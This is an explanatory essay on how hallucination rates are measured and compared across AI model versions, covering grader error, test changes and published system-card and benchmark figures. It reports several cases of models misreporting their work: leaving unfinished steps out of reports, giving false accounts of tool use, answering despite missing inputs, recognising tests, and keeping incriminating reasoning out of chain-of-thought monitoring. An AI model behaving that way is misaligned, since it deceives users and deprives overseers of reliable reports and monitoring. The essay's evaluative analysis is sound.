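Experts are too slow and expensive to check tens of thousands of claims, so evaluators often use automated graders. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers it passes. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 on both versions, and flags 5% of the old version's answers and 4% of the new version's. Correcting for the grader's mistakes gives error rates of about 2.6% and 1.3%, so the error rate fell by half even though the share of flagged answers fell by only a fifth.

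A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests recovers the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to automated graders. For error rates it becomes:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old version this gives 0.02 ÷ 0.77, or 2.6%, and for the new version 0.01 ÷ 0.77, or 1.3%. In 1,000 answers from the old version, 26 would contain errors. The grader would flag 50 answers, 21 with errors and 29 correct. In 1,000 answers from the new version, 13 would contain errors, and the grader would flag 40 answers, 10 with errors and 30 correct. The observed rate fell by only 20% while the true rate halved, because most of the flagged answers were correct and the number of these false alarms barely changed between versions.

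The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. If the specificity were 0.98, the corrected rates would be 3.8% for the old version and 2.6% for the new one, a reduction of a third. If it were 0.96, they would be 1.3% and zero. Experts would need to check the grader's verdicts on about 1,100 correct answers to estimate a specificity of 0.97 to within one percentage point.

The formula also assumes that the grader works equally well on both versions. Newer models may make subtler mistakes that are harder for a grader to spot. If the grader's sensitivity dropped from 0.80 to 0.60 on the new version while the true error rate stayed at 2.6%, the observed rate would fall from 5% to 4.5%. A developer could then report a 10% reduction in errors even though the true rate had not changed. Experts need to check samples from both versions to detect this.

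Several studies compared automated graders of medical answers with people, and some of the results look reassuring. In *ClinHallu* (2026), which tests models that reason about medical images, a grader agreed with two medically trained raters on 90% to 92% of hallucination labels, while the raters agreed with each other on 91% to 93%. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), a grader checked individual claims about clinical cases and agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), GPT-4o matched reference judgments on 94% of 100 items, compared with 80% to 89% for three medical students. With only 100 items, GPT-4o's true agreement could be between about 88% and 97%.

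High overall agreement can hide poor detection of errors. If 10% of answers contained errors, a grader that passed everything would still agree with a perfect expert 90% of the time. *CLExEval* (2026) tested graders only on clinical answers that human experts had agreed were failures. Even the strictest grader, GPT-4o-mini, approved nearly half of them, and a specialized medical model approved the most.

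Graders can also overcount. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), which tested whether medical models reveal patients' diagnoses, compared a grader with a human annotator on 300 outputs. The grader reported 51 diagnoses, including all 32 that the annotator found. The other 19 were false alarms, mostly because the grader treated symptoms as a diagnosis. In a hallucination test, a grader like this would overstate both versions' hallucination rates and understate any relative improvement.

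Automated graders vary widely in accuracy. Monperrus gave five models a list of known false statements and asked which of them appeared in each biography. GPT-4o-mini found 34% of those present, and only a quarter of its reports were correct. Gemini 3 Pro found 88%, and 99% of its reports were correct. This was easier than finding unknown errors, because the graders had the list. GPT-4o-mini came last here but was the strictest grader in *CLExEval*, so success at one grading task is weak evidence of success at another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found that graders' rankings changed from one benchmark to the next.

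### When the grader changes

Automated graders are also models, and their developers replace them with new versions. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and replaced only the grader, and the scores changed. Grading did not improve robustly across successive releases from MiniMax M2 to M2.7. Among Qwen3 graders of increasing size, it improved robustly only from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

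In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, all five grader updates changed how harshly the grader marked. Agreement with human scores rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by a larger amount when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. If an update made a hallucination grader more lenient, the next model it assessed would seem to hallucinate less.

The simplest safeguard is to mark both versions' answers with the same grader, which means rerunning the old version or keeping its answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends that evaluators who must switch graders first try the new one on a fixed set of answers from the same field. If the new grader is only consistently stricter or more lenient, they can adjust the scores. If it ranks the answers differently, they have to mark everything again, and if it cannot tell good answers from bad ones, they should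 not publish the results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because graders, datasets and policies change. Errors in running a test can also shift the results. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on its HealthBench test because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Checking surprising results by hand catches some of these problems, though developers have less reason to investigate a surprisingly good score. When GPT-5.5 scored unusually low on a test about hateful content, OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate such content, which its rules allow.

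### Leaked questions and prompts chosen for failure

Even with perfect marking, the prompts can favor the newer version. If a test is public, its questions and answers may end up in the data used to train later models. The newer version is more likely to have been trained on them, so it may have memorized answers that the old version had to work out. In the hospital example, the new version's lead would disappear if 15 of the 35 errors it fixed were on leaked questions. Replacing the questions, as the AI company Vectara did for its hallucination leaderboard, addresses the leak, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless the evaluator reruns the old models.

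Collecting prompts that the old version got wrong helps developers focus on known weaknesses, but it creates a less obvious problem for comparing versions. Those failures are partly due to chance, so even the same model will do better on a second attempt, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, a model always fails on 50, fails half the time on another 100 and never fails on the rest. In one run it makes about 100 errors, and the evaluator saves those prompts as a test. The test contains all 50 prompts the model always fails and about 50 that it fails half the time. If the same model took this test, it would fail on all of the first group and about half of the second, for about 75 errors. If the evaluator used the original 100 failures as the old version's score, an unchanged model would appear to have cut its errors by about 25%.

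Rerunning the old version on the saved prompts removes this effect, since it too would now make 75 errors, but a second bias remains. Suppose the new version fixes 20 of the 50 hopeless prompts but starts failing on 20 prompts that the old version always got right. Across all 1,000 prompts, both versions make about 100 errors. On the saved test, the new version makes 55 errors and the old version makes 75, an apparent reduction of 27%. The test misses the 20 new errors because it could not have included prompts that the old version always got right.

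OpenAI's results on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, for instance, come from a test of this kind. OpenAI acknowledges this bias for a different test in the GPT-6 Astra card, where it calls older models' lower scores "expected" because the prompts were designed to make those models fail. The bias can also run the other way. A critic who collects the prompts behind a new version's worst mistakes and tries them on the old version will tend to find the old one better. A random sample of the prompts that staff send avoids both problems, though it needs to be larger because errors will be rarer.

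### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

An early argument about whether ChatGPT was getting worse involved several of these problems. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The general press covered this result in articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

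Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4's March version almost always answered "prime" and its June version "composite". They argued that both versions were mostly guessing and that only the guess had changed. A law firm would repeat the mistake if it tested a model only on invented court cases, since a version that called every case fake would get a perfect score.

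Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities from its behavior in response to a particular prompt. Post-training can change behavior sharply while leaving capabilities intact. They saw no evidence in the paper that GPT-4 had lost any capability, though they agreed that a change in behavior could disrupt products built on the model.

Chen and colleagues then revised the paper to include 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 classified nearly every number as composite. Its answers averaged four characters, down from 638, because it no longer worked through the problem when asked to.

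The revised figures don't show that the March version could test for primes. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, as their last digit shows. A model that rejected only those composites and called all the remaining numbers prime would score about 84% on this test, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with small factors for this reason. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and judged the logic mostly sound, with some arithmetic errors. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the model listed possible divisors without trying them. Neither side's data show what the March version was doing, but the choice of composites clearly affects how large the decline looks.

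The measured change in GPT-4's coding ability depended on how the code was graded. Chen and colleagues first measured how often the output would run exactly as written, and found that this fell from 52% in the earlier version to 10% in the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version had added text around the code, and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for the revised paper and found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70% between the two versions. The June version was better at writing code but worse at following the instruction to output only code, so software that relied on receiving only code would still have broken.

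The revised paper also tested the models on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, which implies that the June version introduced errors on between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some answers would have changed without any update. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a separate opinion survey, and the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than repeated runs could explain.

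This check for self-disagreement is one of the paper's most useful features, and later studies of drift have added little to it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of these studies. In one, Kirgis and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, while its name stayed the same. By the second test, the model's mix of harmful and helpful behavior over long conversations had flipped. According to the review, none of these studies reports the smallest change its method could have detected.

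## Developers' own tests at each release

Before releasing a model, developers test it against older ones, often on user conversations that outsiders can't obtain. OpenAI has published hallucination results with many of its releases since August 2025, but it has kept changing the prompts and measures.

| Release | Prompts | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with browsing | 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims false, against 12.7% for o3 |
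| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Typical ChatGPT prompts on five topics, with browsing | Hallucination rate under 1% on each topic |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | High-stakes prompts | Rate down 26.8% with search, 19.7% without |
| | User-flagged conversations | Rate down 22.5% with search, 9.6% without |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | User-flagged conversations | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, 3% fewer responses with an error |
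| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | High-stakes prompts | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| | User-flagged conversations | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged conversations | Fewer responses with any error, fewer repeats of the flagged error |

### Ordinary conversations

For GPT-5, OpenAI measured errors in answers to questions people ask ChatGPT in everyday use. The share of false claims fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers. The share of responses with at least one major false claim fell further, from 22.0% to 4.8%.

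OpenAI also gave the average number of correct claims per response, 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3, which allows a rough estimate of the number of false ones. If 7.7 correct claims were 87.3% of o3's total, o3 made about 8.8 claims per response, of which 1.1 were false. The same calculation gives 0.3 false claims for gpt-5-thinking. The newer model therefore made about 0.5 fewer correct claims and 0.8 fewer false claims per response. Its false claims came to about 34 per 100 responses, but only about five of those responses had a major one, so its errors were mostly minor or concentrated in a few responses.

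A later update to GPT-5 did slightly worse on a different test, SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions. Between the August 15 and October 3 versions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI published these results in the GPT-5 system card's addendum on sensitive conversations, where an accountant checking whether ChatGPT had become less reliable would be unlikely to look.

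OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, describes the method in more detail. OpenAI chose prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An automated grader with web access checked the responses for factual errors, and OpenAI calculated the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with a major error. A second language model picked out the prompts on five topics: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate was below 1% on all five. Medicine was not one of the topics, and OpenAI reported on health separately with HealthBench, which scores answers against a rubric instead of counting false claims.

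The rate of below 1% is presumably a share of claims rather than responses. If GPT-5.2 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, as gpt-5-thinking did, a 1% rate could put a false claim in as many as 7% of its responses. At that rate, a tax adviser who asked 15 questions a day would get about one response with a false claim each day. The adviser's questions are also probably harder than the typical tax question in ChatGPT, which may be about a filing deadline.

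When OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 Thinking and its predecessors on the full set of December prompts, it found the new model only "on par with" the older ones or "slightly better". Comparing August's 4.5% with December's figure of under 1% would instead suggest that errors had fallen by more than three-quarters in four months.

OpenAI's test probably changed between August and December. Aigazine, an AI news site, gives false-claim rates of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, though these figures do not appear in the text of OpenAI's card. If they are right, GPT-5 Thinking's rate fell from 4.5% on the August test to 1.1% on the December test. Yet the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. An update to the model could have caused this, but OpenAI more likely changed the prompts, or how the grader divided responses into claims and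 decided which errors were major.

The size of a reported improvement also depends on the baseline. In Aigazine's figures, GPT-5.2's share of false claims was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 had been less accurate than GPT-5.

### High-stakes prompts

In March 2026, OpenAI began reporting results on prompts from fields where errors do the most harm, such as medicine, law and finance. It tested GPT-5.3 Instant on a set of these prompts and on a set of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It compared the results with those of unnamed "prior models" and gave only relative reductions. The system card for GPT-5.3 Instant has no section on factual accuracy.

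OpenAI used similar descriptions for the two tests of GPT-5.5 Instant in May. A reader might therefore try to combine the results to find the total improvement over both releases. After a 26.8% reduction, 73.2% of the original errors remain, and after a further 52.5% reduction, 47.5% of those remain:

0.732 × 0.475 = 0.348

This suggests a 65% fall, but the calculation is valid only if OpenAI used the same prompts, grader, web setting and version of GPT-5.3 Instant both times. The version had probably changed, judging by HealthBench answer lengths, and OpenAI's announcements do not establish that the rest stayed the same. The May announcement doesn't give a web setting. With the March figure for answers without search, the same calculation gives a 62% fall. For user-flagged conversations, it gives 51% or 43%, depending on the March web setting.

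The two results may not measure the same thing. OpenAI's May announcement reports "fewer hallucinated claims", but its March announcement refers only to "hallucination rates", which could be per claim or per response. Those two rates can change by very different amounts, as they did with GPT-5.5.

Chaining results across releases is even riskier for flagged conversations if OpenAI collects new ones as its models change. In the invented example of regression to the mean, a new version that was no more accurate overall appeared to make 27% fewer errors on prompts its predecessor had failed. Two such releases in a row would appear to cut errors by 47% (1 − 0.73²) without any real improvement.

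OpenAI's May figure also combines several fields. If legal prompts accounted for a quarter of GPT-5.3 Instant's false claims, a 52.5% overall reduction could mean no improvement in law and a 70% reduction in the other fields. Law firms and hospitals therefore need separate results for their own fields.

The announcement gives no absolute rates, so any rate that a website attributes to it must come from somewhere else. The source could be another OpenAI document, a guess, or a mix-up between two tests.

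The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI's grader treats claims that a model later takes back. In one sample conversation, a user asks whether an algebra solution looks right. GPT-5.5 Instant first says that it is correct and that the user factored properly, then checks the answer, finds that it fails, identifies the mistake and solves the problem. OpenAI prefers this response to GPT-5.3 Instant's, which also starts by approving the work but ends with a wrong answer. A grader would find several false claims in the preferred response if it checked every claim, but none if it checked only the conclusion. The difference matters because a doctor who reads only the first line of an answer would miss a later correction.

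### The GPT-6 Astra figures

The hallucination section of GPT-6 Astra's system card, published in September 2026, covers only conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. It measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the specific error the user had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings.

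Counting repeated errors shows whether a new model has fixed a known complaint, but the repeated-error rate and the overall error rate can change by different amounts. Suppose the old model makes an error in 60 of 100 flagged conversations, and in 30 of them it repeats the flagged error. The new model makes an error in 50 and repeats the flagged one in only 10. Repeated errors have fallen by two-thirds, but responses that contain only other errors have risen from 30 to 40. Staff who had learned to look for the old mistakes would have to find these other ones instead.

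Users can also flag only the errors they notice. A wrong date for a well-known event is easy to spot, but few people would notice misgrounding, so a test built from flagged conversations probably contains too few subtle errors. If a new model made fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, its score could improve while its errors became harder for a professional to catch.

OpenAI kept this test for its next releases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both have sections on cases flagged by users. Keeping the same conversations and grader as well would let readers track accuracy across releases.

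OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a different number. Its results table lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The benchmark probably measures misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, rather than errors in general. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" that counts such claims. OpenAI also says that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. A typical failure might be a model offering to email a client when it has no access to email. If that is what the benchmark measures, the 4.2% is little guide to how often Astra gets a drug dose or a tax rule wrong. For legal work, the announcement includes a testimonial from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, but no error rate.

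The figure also changed during the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement from September 3. Copies up to 3:11 p.m. listed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. At 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI had restored the original figures by the following evening. The implied reduction from Sol to Astra rose from 66% to 79%, then returned to 66%.

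OpenAI told Forlini that most of its evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model, the test setup and the run. That variation matters little for a score of 90%, but it is nearly as large as a rate of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the benchmark and omits even the number of test items. With 500 items, the margin of error on 4.2% would be about 1.8 percentage points, and with 5,000 it would be about 0.6. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by last-minute revisions but wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revised a score.

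The reasoning setting also matters. According to a note in the announcement, scores are "the maximum at any effort", which for an error rate presumably means the best result at any setting. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where most use occurs, and capability tests at the highest. A test of factual accuracy could belong to either group, but a clinic that uses the fast default would learn more from the result at the lowest setting.

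### Missing images and broken searches

Developers also test how a model behaves when it lacks something it needs in order to answer. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reports these tests under "deception", a category that includes invented facts and citations as well as false reports of what a tool did.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |
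| Conversations like those that led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, looser output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

For the missing-image tests, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted how often the model tried to answer anyway. Some prompts had strict output rules, such as replying only with an integer. These rules barely changed GPT-5.1 Thinking's failure rate but raised GPT-5.2 Thinking's by 35 percentage points. OpenAI's explanation is that the newer model prioritized following the format over stating that it could not answer. This accounts for only part of the increase between the two models, because failures rose by 20 points even with the looser format.

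An accounting firm might use software that sends scanned invoices to a model and asks for only the total. If a scan fails to attach, that instruction leaves the model no way to report the problem, and an invented total looks like a real one. Allowing the model to reply that there is no image should help, but a 54% failure rate is still far too high for the firm to rely on the model's reply, so the software itself should check that the image is there.

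The overall rate in real conversations could fall to 1.6% even though failures with missing images rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. If one conversation in 1,000 had a missing image, that rise would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. The fall is also smaller when measured from GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.1, which had an unusually high rate. OpenAI describes the 1.6% as only slightly lower than GPT-5's rate.

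OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. A model failed if its final answer did not acknowledge that it couldn't search. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. That ratio could mean failure rates of 50% and 5%, or of 1% and 0.1%, but the direction is encouraging. A lawyer who asks whether a statute is still in force needs to know if the answer comes from old training data, even if it is right.

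OpenAI ran this test without the standing instructions that discourage such behavior in its own products, so both models would probably fail less often in ChatGPT. A legal research tool that another company builds on Astra may not include those instructions, and its failure rate could be closer to the one in the test.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the system card that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model might review eleven of twelve contracts, fail to open the last one and report that the review is finished. Every statement about the eleven contracts could be accurate, so neither a claim-level hallucination rate nor a lawyer checking those statements would reveal the omission.

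None of the seven highlights that Mowshowitz lists from the card concerns factual accuracy. Neither does any heading in OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which emphasizes professional outputs, coding and computer use. OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognize when it was being tested. A model that can recognize tests may report obstacles more carefully in them than in ordinary work. Partly for this reason, Mowshowitz takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

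### What only developers can see

Developers can look at real use before a model is released to everyone. To get the 1.6% figure for GPT-5.2, OpenAI gave the model to some users in a trial and ran automated monitors on a large sample of their conversations. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, so they could flag answers that were more confident than the reasoning behind them. Someone who sees only the final answer can't detect this mismatch, even if the answer is wrong.

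This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it may not reflect ordinary use. But if a later model has a lower deception rate by this method, OpenAI will have to establish whether the model deceived users less or left less evidence of deception in its chain of thought.

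Developers also have the result for every prompt, so they could count the errors a new version introduces. But OpenAI's published results for these releases give only totals and relative changes. OpenAI could publish a four-number paired table, like the one in the hospital example, for each of medicine, law and finance without revealing any user's conversation.

Outsiders also have to trust that the tested model is the one they will use. OpenAI says it tested Astra in its research environment or through its developer interface, and that ChatGPT's answers may differ slightly. Larger differences are possible. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version of the model. Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

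Internal tests are of little use for choosing between developers. The table that gives Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% has no figures for Anthropic's Claude models or Google's Gemini, and competitors can't produce them without OpenAI's prompts and grader.

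## Public benchmarks rerun on new models

Outsiders can put the same questions to every developer's models and repeat the test when a new version appears. Three public benchmarks that work this way report "hallucination rates", but the rates measure different things. AA-Omniscience measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't give the right one. HalluHard measures how often the sources a model cites fail to support its claims, and Vectara's leaderboard measures how often a model's summary of a document includes information the document doesn't support.

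### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 as a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and business. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that an automated agent wrote the questions from official documents and other authoritative publications. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number, that only an expert would be likely to know. The agent revised or dropped ambiguous questions. For example, it revised a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

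The agent also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough. The error rates are therefore high partly by design, and they don't predict how often a model will be wrong about the more ordinary questions a doctor or accountant asks.

The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong. An automated grader then sorts each response into one of four categories. For a question that requires the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

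The main score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the Net Score, is:

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, which is the same penalty as a confidence threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' proposed scheme. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued at the launch that guessing can be useful in some work, such as writing new software features, but that a model should never make up facts. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

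Artificial Analysis calculates the guessing rate separately, and partial answers complicate the formula:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 partially right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 18. Its guessing rate is 30%, which is the 12 wrong answers divided by the 40 questions it didn't get fully right. If the grader treated partial answers as wrong, the rate would be 55%. A model can therefore lower its guessing rate by giving vaguer answers. Rounding 24.8 to 25 may be harmless for coal coke, but it could matter for a tax rate.

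### OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Artificial Analysis has tested several generations of OpenAI's models. The effort settings in this table show how much reasoning the model does, with "xhigh" and "max" above "high".

| Model and effort | Question set | Accuracy | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | v1 | 39% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1 | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | v1 | 4 points below GPT-6 Astra | 92% |
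| GPT-6 Astra (max) | v1 | 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | v1.1 | Below Claude Fable 5.2's 79% | 59% |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the guessing rate rose but the number of wrong answers fell. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 failed to answer 61 correctly and guessed on 81% of those, giving about 49 wrong answers. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 correctly and guessed on 86% of those, giving about 37. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy at the time, but third on the index because it rarely abstained.

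The large improvement came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its guessing rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that accuracy had not fallen. If accuracy rose from 58% to 62%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from about 39 to 19 per 100 questions. OpenAI also found an improvement in a quite different test, where Astra made fewer errors than Sol on conversations that users had flagged.

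Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this apparent partial reversal may reflect changes that Artificial Analysis had made to the test in October. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, then added new ones and corrected others. It also now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader instead of a Gemini model. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

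Dropping easy questions lowers a model's accuracy but barely affects its guessing rate, because the formula for that rate excludes correctly answered questions. New questions could raise the rate if models are more likely to guess on them, and a new grader could distinguish partial from wrong answers differently. Chance is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap, since the combined margin of error from the number of questions is less than five points. Establishing whether GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra would require testing both models on the same questions.

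Artificial Analysis also tested GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software code because it was more likely to omit key facts. The guessing rate doesn't capture these omissions or the unreported obstacles that OpenAI found in its own tests of the GPT-6.2 models.

These results all combine six domains, and performance varies between them. Jackson and colleagues found that the best models in the six domains came from three different developers. Charts on the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, shade each model's Net Score in law, health, business and the other domains relative to the highest and lowest scores in that domain. A hospital can use them to see which models do relatively well in health. But the shading compares models with each other, so it is little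 help in working out how much a new version has changed in how often it guesses about health.

### Low guessing rates and the effort setting

Rates also vary widely between developers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort guessed on 50% of the questions it missed. At high effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11%, up from 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, released about a month earlier. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, lists this rise among Carbon's drawbacks.

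The rise depends on the effort setting, however. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at medium effort with a guessing rate of 4%, about the same as Argon's at high effort. Moving Carbon from medium to high effort changed the rate about as much as replacing Argon with Carbon at high effort. A company that upgraded and chose the lower setting might see no increase. News coverage can also omit the setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a figure that matches the medium setting, while Huxiu's 11% matches the high one. A reader who saw Huxiu's article in October and Voss's in November could conclude that Google had cut the rate by more than half in two weeks.

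A low guessing rate is also a poor measure of how much a model knows. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that could not handle a law firm's research. On the current leaderboard, another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate. A model that knows very little can still achieve a low rate by abstaining on nearly every question it can't answer.

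The most accurate model on the current leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort, answers 79% of questions correctly. Its Net Score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly, so its guessing rate is about 57% (12 ÷ 21), close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. By contrast, Voss reports that Carbon's guessing rate of 4.2% was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. At 45% accuracy, Carbon would give about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions.

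| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium), if 45% accurate | 45 | 2 | 53 |

Fable gives 34 more right answers than Carbon and about 10 more wrong ones. If partial answers and abstentions do neither good nor harm, Fable is the better choice as long as a wrong answer does less than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That threshold is lower if Carbon's accuracy is higher than 45%. A pharmacist who can look up anything the model doesn't know might reasonably prefer Carbon, despite its lower accuracy.

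Artificial Analysis' composite ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy twice the weight of the guessing rate. Carbon's 39-point advantage over Opus 5.5 on the guessing rate therefore counted the same as a 19.5-point advantage in accuracy. A buyer who worries more about wrong answers would need to give the guessing rate more weight.

### The case for testing without search

One objection to AA-Omniscience is that many professionals use models with web search, which might find the correct filing deadline online instead of guessing it from memory. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs some knowledge to search well. It has to understand a question's acronyms and context to write a useful query, and it has to recognize gaps in its knowledge before it decides to search. They suggest that models with little knowledge but a low guessing rate may suit systems that pass difficult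 questions to other tools.

This is a good argument for measuring the guessing rate, but it doesn't show that the rate predicts errors with search turned on. Measuring those errors requires testing the model with search. The closed-book result is more directly useful when a firm blocks web access or a search tool fails without warning.

Another objection is that the grader does not account for hedging. It uses the "not attempted" category only when a response gives no answer. If a model writes that the figure is probably 28.0 but that the user should check, the answer counts as wrong, just as it would if the model had stated it with confidence. Yet the warning could lead an accountant to check the figure instead of copying it into a report. A new version that hedged more of its wrong answers would be safer to use, but its guessing rate would stay the same.

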